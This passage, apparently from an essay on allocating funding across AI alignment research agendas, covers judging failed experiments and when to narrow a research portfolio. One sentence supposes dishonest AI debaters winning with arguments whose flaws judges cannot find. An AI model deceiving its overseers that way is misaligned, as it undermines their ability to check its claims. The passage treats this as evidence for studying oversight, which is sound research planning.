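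Funders should interpret failed experiments with similar care. The 1954 ulcer study was large and careful, but its method would have missed the bacterium even if it had been there. Before a funder closes an agenda, someone should check whether the experiment could have detected success, and a second team should repeat it using a different method. A failure that contradicts the agenda's central assumption deserves much more weight than one that could be due to a small team or a weak model. The evidence against debate would be strong if dishonest debaters kept winning with arguments whose flaws nobody could find, across several kinds of question and with well-trained judges.

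Three other developments can justify narrowing even if B's own prospects haven't changed. Researchers may find that B depends on everything A needs and something more, so B can't serve as a backup if A fails. The time left may become shorter than B needs. Or A may reach a stage, such as a very large training run, at which a partial effort is worthless and success depends on the last few people or dollars. Returns are then increasing, so the argument for splitting the budget no longer holds.
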